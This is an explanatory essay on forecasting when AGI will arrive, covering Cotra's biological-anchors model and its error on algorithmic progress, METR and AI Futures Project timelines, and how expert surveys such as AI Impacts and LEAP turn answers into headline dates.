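Strict criteria can also work as intended and still give a result that surprises people. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Many readers would have said that the predicted restriction had happened.

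Another option is to have a few specialists vote on a narrow question. To decide whether AI's help with a Millennium problem was "substantial", LEAP would ask five mathematicians in the field whether the AI's contribution was original and important, and whether people could probably have solved the problem without it. They would be judging a specific proof, which is much easier than judging AI in general.

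A larger future panel can judge broader questions, such as whether AGI exists. But by 2050, experts who grew up with AI might expect far more of "AGI" than today's experts do, so the criteria should include today's definition, the mix of experts on the panel and the share of votes needed. LEAP's panel can also estimate a number that nobody publishes, such as the share of electricity that AI uses, though the estimate will contain the panel's errors.

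Researchers can even score forecasters without ever settling the outcome, by comparing each person's answers with other people's. Murphy and colleagues plan to explore such methods. These methods are useful for rewarding honest effort, but they would miss a mistake that the whole panel shares.

Some questions are best left unscored. For example, Murphy and colleagues did not score answers on LEAP's scale comparing AI with electricity or the wheel, which they called "inherently subjective". They still learn something from how the answers change.

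### The dispute over LEAP's first report

A vote by a future panel creates a further problem, because it is easy to confuse the share of the vote with the probability of the event. LEAP's own report made this mistake when Murphy and colleagues released it on 10 November 2025. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world in 2030 most closely matching a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can surpass the best human workers, and a 28% chance of it most closely matching a "slow" scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant.

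LEAP had asked the panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard first criticised the question on 14 November for offering only three scenarios, of which even the slowest included household robots that could load a dishwasher. Connacher Murphy, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that the report should say "best matching" but defended presenting the answers as probabilities. On 20 November Bouchard raised the more serious objection that a panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer, 30%, as one who is 99% sure of it.

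Forecasts in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning the presidency, though they projected that she would win only 56–60% of electoral college votes, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*.

For LEAP's question, the share that a panelist should expect on average is:

expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it happens + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" anyway

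Three panelists could all answer 23% while believing very different things:

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 23% |
| 6% | 70% | 20% | 23% |
| 0% | Not relevant | 23% | 23% |

The person in the last row is certain that rapid progress won't happen, and merely expects some colleagues to see it differently.

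If the whole panel is sure to recognise the right scenario, the expected share equals the probability, which may be why the shortcut looked harmless. Even then, panelists would have to report an average, which LEAP's scoring rule rewards, but many would more naturally give the most likely result. Bouchard's example is a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might well answer 100%.

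By 2 December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but the report still can't give the experts' probabilities for the scenario, because nobody collected them. If the institute could mistake the question for one about probability, some panelists may have done so too, and the 23% could mix answers to two questions.

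LEAP's 2026 question about AGI was better in this respect because the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for a probability. But the 80% is the probability of a majority vote by the panel, and an expert who distrusts the panel might give a different probability for AGI itself. The simplest remedy is to ask for both probabilities.

### Signs that a claim can't be tested

- It has no date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease". However long people wait, that day could still be ahead.
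- The main verb is "could" or "may". "AI could end Alzheimer's by 2050" remains true if Alzheimer's is as common in 2050 as it is now.
- Almost anything would satisfy it. "AI will transform healthcare by 2050" might come true through a chatbot that books appointments.
- The number has no unit, like Hyzy's 5.8 × 10²⁰-fold gain in technological capability.
- It includes a ready-made excuse. Take "Poverty will end by 2100 if governments use AI wisely." If poverty remains, the forecaster can always reply that they didn't.
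- Nobody in particular decides. "By 2100 experts will agree that AI was humanity's greatest invention" gives no clue as to which experts, or how many of them.

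## Estimating when AGI will arrive from trends in computing

The sample claim needs AGI to arrive early enough to spread through almost every part of life by 2050. One way to estimate a date is to extend trends in computing, as Kurzweil did, but to count spending and better algorithms as well as the price of chips. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI.
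2. Estimate how fast effective compute is growing. This is the amount of computation that developers use, multiplied by gains in how efficiently their algorithms use it. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.
3. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the amount needed.

The best-known version of this method comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, which she wrote while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, which Cotra describes as AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Later writers mostly treat her forecasts for TAI as forecasts for AGI, though AGI could exist for years before the economy grew that fast.

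### How much computation AGI needs

Nobody has trained an AGI, so Cotra looked for comparisons in nature. She measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime of learning. Cotra raised this estimate a thousandfold, partly because AI needs far more examples than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read.

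At the other extreme is everything that animal brains have computed since the first neurons evolved, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was a tiny creature with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She put more weight on estimates based on today's neural networks:

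training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. KP^α is the number of training examples, which grows with P, the number of adjustable values in the model (about 3 × 10¹⁴). H, the horizon, is roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback comes almost at once when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take months when it is learning to run a research project. Cotra was least sure of H, and lengthening it from a minute to a year multiplies the result by about 500,000.

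| Anchor | What training AGI would resemble | FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning up to age 32 | About 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | About 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Training with far fewer examples, in line with the size of the human genome | Between the short and medium horizons | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a network on tasks lasting hours or days | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
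| Long horizon | Training a network on tasks lasting months or years | About 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Repeating the work of all animal brains | About 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Unknown | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's personal judgements. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She also ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷, because if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

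### When the two meet

The middle of these estimates is about 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time needed to close the gap is:

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

At 3.6-fold growth a year, roughly what Cotra expected, compute would take 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years, to grow by 12 orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold growth, it would take 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 12 years. Counting from 2020, AGI would arrive in about 2042 at the slower rate or 2032 at the faster one.

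Cotra's own dates were later than 2042. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary of her report by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives them as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Growth slows in her full model because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever.

### What went wrong with the forecast

Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) and concluded that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right. Progress since 2020 has come largely from giant data centres, as she predicted, and her forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was near 200%.

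Alexander took the comparison from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model adds the effect of AI on AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he divided this research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. His median date for AGI was 2043, about ten years earlier than Cotra's. Crox replaced the inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, which showed computation growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, or 10.7-fold combined before the two factors were rounded. This moved the model's date to about 2030.

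Alexander attributes this to faster growth, but that was only one of two changes Crox made. Faster growth alone moved the model's standard run from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and extrapolating from that point reduced the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². With both changes, the model gave late 2028. The date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios, two of which allow for growth to slow. So the underestimate of algorithmic progress explains a large part of the error in the successor model, but perhaps only half, and the rest comes from a guess about how much AI research AI could already do.

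Cotra had warned readers about the weak input, writing that of the model's four main parts, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown that measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or roughly 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered the rate to about 1.3-fold because she reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this one, whereas transformative AI might need progress on several skills at once. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research showed that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains.

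### How a sensitivity analysis would have helped

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how far the answer moves. Cotra's expected total of 3.6 implies that computation itself would grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 ÷ 1.3). Here is what happens to the twelve-order gap if that stays fixed and only the algorithms change:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Total growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
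|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's estimate) | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 1.7-fold (the AlexNet result, unadjusted) | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's measurement) | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by more than eight years, while correcting only the growth in computation, from 2.8-fold to 3.6-fold, brings it forward by less than four. Cotra could have made a table like this in an afternoon and seen that the input she had studied least was one of the inputs that affected the date most.

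The older studies she consulted would not have given her the right number. They suggested that the computation needed for a task halves every 13 to 36 months, which means gains of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year and dates between about 2037 and 2042. To reach the early 2030s, she would have had to consider a rate well outside the published evidence. She gave readers a spreadsheet in which they could change the inputs, but as Alexander notes, her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

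### What the critics got right

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to identifying the error, with two criticisms that have held up. He predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the forecast was too confident because it treated quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single numbers. Using a range for each would have given the early dates more probability.

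The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on one assumption, that Moore's Law, the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors and for computing to get cheaper, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even an absurdly wasteful method of producing AGI becomes affordable. The assumption turned out not to matter much, because AI has advanced so fast that AGI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's Law ends. But his broader point was that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses, and his secondary example of such a guess was algorithmic progress.

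Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method entirely. Some of his three arguments have held up better than others.

He didn't trust the biological comparisons. Alexander replies that the choice of anchor made little difference, since the high and low ones roughly cancel out and the medium horizon alone gives almost the same date. That is true of the average, but it doesn't show that the medium horizon is correct. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the short and long horizons give dates nearly 13 years apart, which is more than the effect of the mistake about algorithms. Crox's requirement is also 5,000 times lower than the one Davidson used. Nobody can say which figure was closest until somebody builds an AGI. The choice matters less if growth is faster, because at 10.7-fold a year the short and long horizons are only seven years apart.

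Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened. The main candidate is the reasoning model, introduced in 2024, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before it answers. Cotra's model measured only the computation used in training. Alexander considers the change too small to have caused much of the error, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes it look more important. Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested each curve on data held back from the fitting. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

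His third argument was that AGI would come before the 2050s because either existing methods would produce results quickly or researchers would have decades to find better ones. Existing methods did produce results quickly. This argument, which didn't depend on estimating any of the inputs, now looks like the strongest of those made about Bio Anchors in 2020 and 2021.

### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

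Algorithmic progress is difficult to measure because developers usually improve their algorithms and buy more computation at the same time. Epoch AI separates the two by comparing models' scores on a general index of capability with the computation used to train them. If a new model matches an older one's score with a third of the computation, the saving comes from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Crox used. At that rate, and with computation still growing 2.8-fold a year, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in ten years.

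Such estimates require outsiders to know how much computation each model took, which companies seldom publish. If outsiders overestimate the computation behind recent models, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa. At sixfold a year, better algorithms would be adding more to effective compute than the growth in computation itself, so algorithmic progress, the input Cotra thought about least, may now be the most important one.

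### Replacing the brain with measured performance

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, still uses effective compute but has dropped the biological anchors. Its model starts from measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The project uses the trend in these "time horizons" for coding to estimate how much effective compute would produce an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The advantage over using a brain or a nematode as an anchor is that each new AI model provides evidence for updating the forecast.

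The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. When the group released a new version of its model in December 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his own forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

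A much larger change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than AGI.

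After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If AI is speeding up its own development, forecasters can no longer treat the growth of effective compute as fixed, and extending past trends in a straight line will give AGI dates that are too late.

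There are reasons to doubt a date as early as 2027. METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Describing progress as "twice as fast" also assumes a scale on which every step is the same size. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so an apparent acceleration could come partly from the scale. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that progress has accelerated but suggests that computing power for experiments is a likely cause, which METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule out. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends more on how many chips Anthropic can obtain than on how capable its models are. Tadepalli adds that evidence about automating AI research is a poor guide to whether the resulting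 systems would master every other field.

The sample claim requires much less than this. If AGI takes ten years to spread, it could arrive as late as 2040 and the claim could still be true. Suppose that AGI requires 10³⁵ FLOP and that effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020. Effective compute has then already grown by about six of the twelve orders of magnitude needed, and growth of only 2.6-fold a year would cover the rest by 2040. Even the long-horizon anchor, at 10³⁸ FLOP, would require only 4.3-fold growth a year. On these figures, AGI would arrive after 2040 only if growth fell to a fraction of its recent rate, or if AGI required something that more computation and better algorithms don't provide, which a trend in effective compute can't rule out.

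## Reading expert surveys of when AGI will arrive

Another way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to ask experts. They can allow for things that a trend in effective compute leaves out, such as the chance that AGI needs a new idea. But it is hard to know how much to trust their forecasts because no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

### The AI Impacts surveys

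AI Impacts, the group that reconstructed Kurzweil's calculation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to people who have recently published at leading venues. It used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022 and has used six venues since 2023.

The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when this will be possible, whether or not anyone has adopted the machines. They ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. HLMI is a higher standard than AGI because it includes physical work such as plumbing. A second question is about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

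| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the next two. Some articles give 2059 as the 2022 round's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because the first announcement, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), put it 37 years away. AI Impacts' report on the last round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) describes the report's results and methods.

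Most people invited to AI Impacts' surveys did not respond. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15% response rate from 18,459 working email addresses, with a $50 reward for taking part. The rate for the 2024 round was 10%, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

The largest change in the HLMI date, 13 years, came between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. Both surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved by an average of only one year. Respondents expected AI to manage most of these tasks within about a decade, so the dates could not shift as much. Even so, it is odd that the forecast for "every task" changed so much more than the forecasts for individual tasks.

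Some analysts suspect that forecasters always put AGI about 15 to 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues mention this pattern but note that the evidence for it comes from a small dataset. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit it well. Their respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the expected wait has shrunk faster than time has passed. The last two figures do fall within the 15-to-25-year range, and another round or two would show whether forecasts stay there.

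### Why "every task" comes decades before "every occupation"

In the 2024 round, the date by which respondents gave full automation a 50% chance was 56 years later than the date for HLMI. This gap makes little sense if both groups understood the questions literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do the surgeon's job. HLMI should therefore bring full or nearly full automation.

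AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, so the surveys don't show individual researchers contradicting themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the gap in the earlier rounds, without settling on one:

- The wording alone may change people's answers, even though both questions describe nearly the same event.
- Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected.
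- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without a major disruption.
- Before the question about full automation, respondents give dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also have to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go.

The last explanation seems the most promising. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. The assumption about science probably explains less, since it would add half a century only if respondents thought a severe disruption was very likely. According to Portfolio, the reason for the gap in the 2024 round is still unclear.

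Rewording the question therefore moved the date by 56 years, while eight years of AI progress, from 2016 to 2024, moved the HLMI date by 19 years. Quoting either date alone makes the forecast seem more precise than it is.

Another result from 2023 is closer to the HLMI date than to the date for full automation. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating each person's rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because the extrapolation assumes that the remaining distance will be no harder than the part already covered.

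### How thousands of answers become one date

"Researchers expect HLMI by 2047" sounds as if somebody lined up all the answers and picked the middle one. The calculation is more complicated:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to the three points. This gives a probability for every year, including those the person never considered.
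3. For each year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from all *n* curves: P(year) = [P₁(year) + P₂(year) + … + Pₙ(year)] ÷ n
4. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years themselves would be hopeless. In 2023 the mean answer for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. But averaging probabilities has its own effects. Here are three imaginary respondents:

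| | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2060 | Chance by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Second respondent | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Third respondent | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 28% | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Two of the three people put the chance by 2040 at 5% or less, but the mean is 28%, nearly all of it due to one optimist. The median is 5%. Both summaries are correct, but a reader who sees only "28%" can't tell that the group was so divided.

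The real respondents were divided too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers, combining the questions about tasks and occupations. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. He also changed the method in several ways to see how far the dates would move:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
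|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published date for occupations is 2116. His version of the original calculation gives 2110.)

Combining the two questions and switching to the median moved the headline date from 2047 to 2073. The shape of the fitted curves hardly mattered, even though some fits were terrible. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. Such errors largely disappeared when the responses were combined.

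Adamczewski says he chose the median over the mean for convenience, and has very little confidence that it is better. He is more confident about combining the questions, because he thinks they describe the same thing. His logic is reasonable, but respondents plainly didn't treat the questions as the same, and 2073 is a compromise between two groups who were thinking about different things. It seems more informative to quote both dates, but few people do. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either result. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

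Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which HLMI will have a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

The 2023 survey puts the chance that the sample claim's AGI arrives by 2050 at a little over 50% if the test is HLMI, and a little under 20% if the test is full automation of labour. AGI also needs time to spread, which lowers the claim's chances on either test, but both tests require more than AGI, which raises them.

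### LEAP's dates for AGI

LEAP's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, used the strict definition from the first section. That definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute fixed the comparison at people's 2025 performance, so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs.

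A footnote to the institute's article describes AGI differently, as a system that exceeds the best human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The longer definition, which appears alongside the results, is the better one to quote with the dates.

The median expert's answers, an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it comes, imply an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, as the first section showed. To find the year when the overall chance reaches 50%, divide by the chance that it happens at all:

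0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625

So the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, which puts the date at 2057 or 2058.

Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result. Suppose three experts give chances of 95%, 80% and 40% that AGI arrives before 2100, and chances of 50%, 90% and 20% that it arrives by 2050 if it comes at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 48%, 72% and 8%, with a median of 48%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

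LEAP's dates are surprisingly late compared with those from AI Impacts. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, and HLMI includes every physical task. LEAP's experts answered 16 months later about a standard that excludes physical work, yet their overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 15 years after 2042. This may be partly because LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and partly because its question requires a product on sale and the agreement of most of the panel, both of which take time. The wording may matter too. LEAP asks about "every primarily non-physical occupation", and in the AI Impacts surveys, people asked about occupations gave much later dates than people asked about tasks.

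### What forecasters thought in 2022

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated long-range questions for four months. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before the launch of ChatGPT. Hadshar reports their median answers on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
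|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts (12 to 15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

In 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2047 if it comes, which together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Their estimate for the middle of the century has about doubled since the 2022 tournament, while their estimate for 2100 has barely changed. Superforecasters apparently already thought in 2022 that AGI would probably come this century, but they now expect it sooner. The experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are slightly lower in 2026 than in 2022, but that difference means little because the tournament included so few experts and the question was different.

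After the tournament, the institute asked the participants about AGI again, this time defining it more strictly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. That is lower than the 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, even though the date is twenty years later. The stricter definition is probably the main reason for the drop, although more superforecasters answered the second question and they had no incentive to be accurate.

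### Who is missing from the samples

AI Impacts finds people to survey through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it uses. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented. They see new models first, and many of them expect AGI soon, so including more of them would probably make the survey's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier.

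Researchers in AI ethics are also missing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on ethics and AI. It isn't clear whether their answers would make the forecast date earlier or later.

The largest missing group is the 85–90% of invited researchers who didn't reply. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), by Grace, the head of AI Impacts, argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. The same could be true of those who find the idea of AGI silly. AI Impacts checked for nonresponse bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, although researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. The check is reassuring about seniority and similar characteristics,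 but it can't show whether people stayed away because of their opinions, since nobody knows what those opinions were.

In each of the first three rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. A different mix of these two groups would therefore also change the survey's forecast, even if nobody changed their mind.

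Recruitment can have a much larger effect when people volunteer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters who joined mainly through posts on X and AI Digest's monthly newsletter. They had very short timelines for HLMI, defined essentially as AI Impacts defines it. People who follow AI news closely enough to enter a forecasting competition are unlikely to have typical views about AI.

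### Why AI companies give earlier dates

Amodei said in January 2026 that AI at the level of Nobel laureates could arrive within one to two years. A few months later, LEAP's median expert put AGI at 2050, if it comes this century. Part of the gap comes from their different standards. Amodei's concerns only what a system can do, while LEAP's also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and success in every non-physical occupation. A system could do Nobel-level research and still miss LEAP's standard by failing at a fifth of an estate agent's desk work. But Amodei's standard is in some ways higher, so definitions alone can't explain a difference of more than twenty years.

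Company leaders also have information that panelists lack. METR based its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on the work of four researchers who spent 11 weeks inside the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it considered the data proprietary, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. LEAP's panel had answered six months before METR published any of this. Even if insiders' early dates are right, they may look unreasonable to outsiders until the products appear.

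AI company leaders have inside knowledge, but they aren't neutral. They are raising money, and people who think AGI is a century away rarely start companies to build it. Academic samples can have this selection bias too, since researchers who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, but it is probably much stronger at the companies.

Forecasters also disagree about which evidence to start from. One team in the 2022 tournament wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they projected from very recent trends or took "the long view". Those who took the long view pointed to about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed to allow for obstacles. Company staff mostly reason from recent trends. The long view is a sensible protection against hype, but forecasters who take it are slow to adjust when something really has changed. LEAP's experts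 may have been too slow to adjust. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

A poll from 1 to 9 October 2026 suggests that some researchers have since moved much closer to the companies. Cybernews asked 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI when AI would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already did, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AI had reached that level or would within five years. The sample is small, and the definition is looser than LEAP's, with no requirement to cover every occupation.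 In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have thought both that it needs one and that it was already here or no more than five years away.

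## Testing the step from AGI to superintelligence

Many forecasts for 2100 assume that once AGI exists, superintelligence will follow. The argument for this dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

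Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, but an AGI might only match the people who build AI today, and they haven't set off an intelligence explosion. It also doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, progress would soon level off.

An AGI that is no cleverer than today's researchers could still make a difference through sheer numbers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of words) a day. A model uses about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on a task that would take a human researcher one day:

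10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

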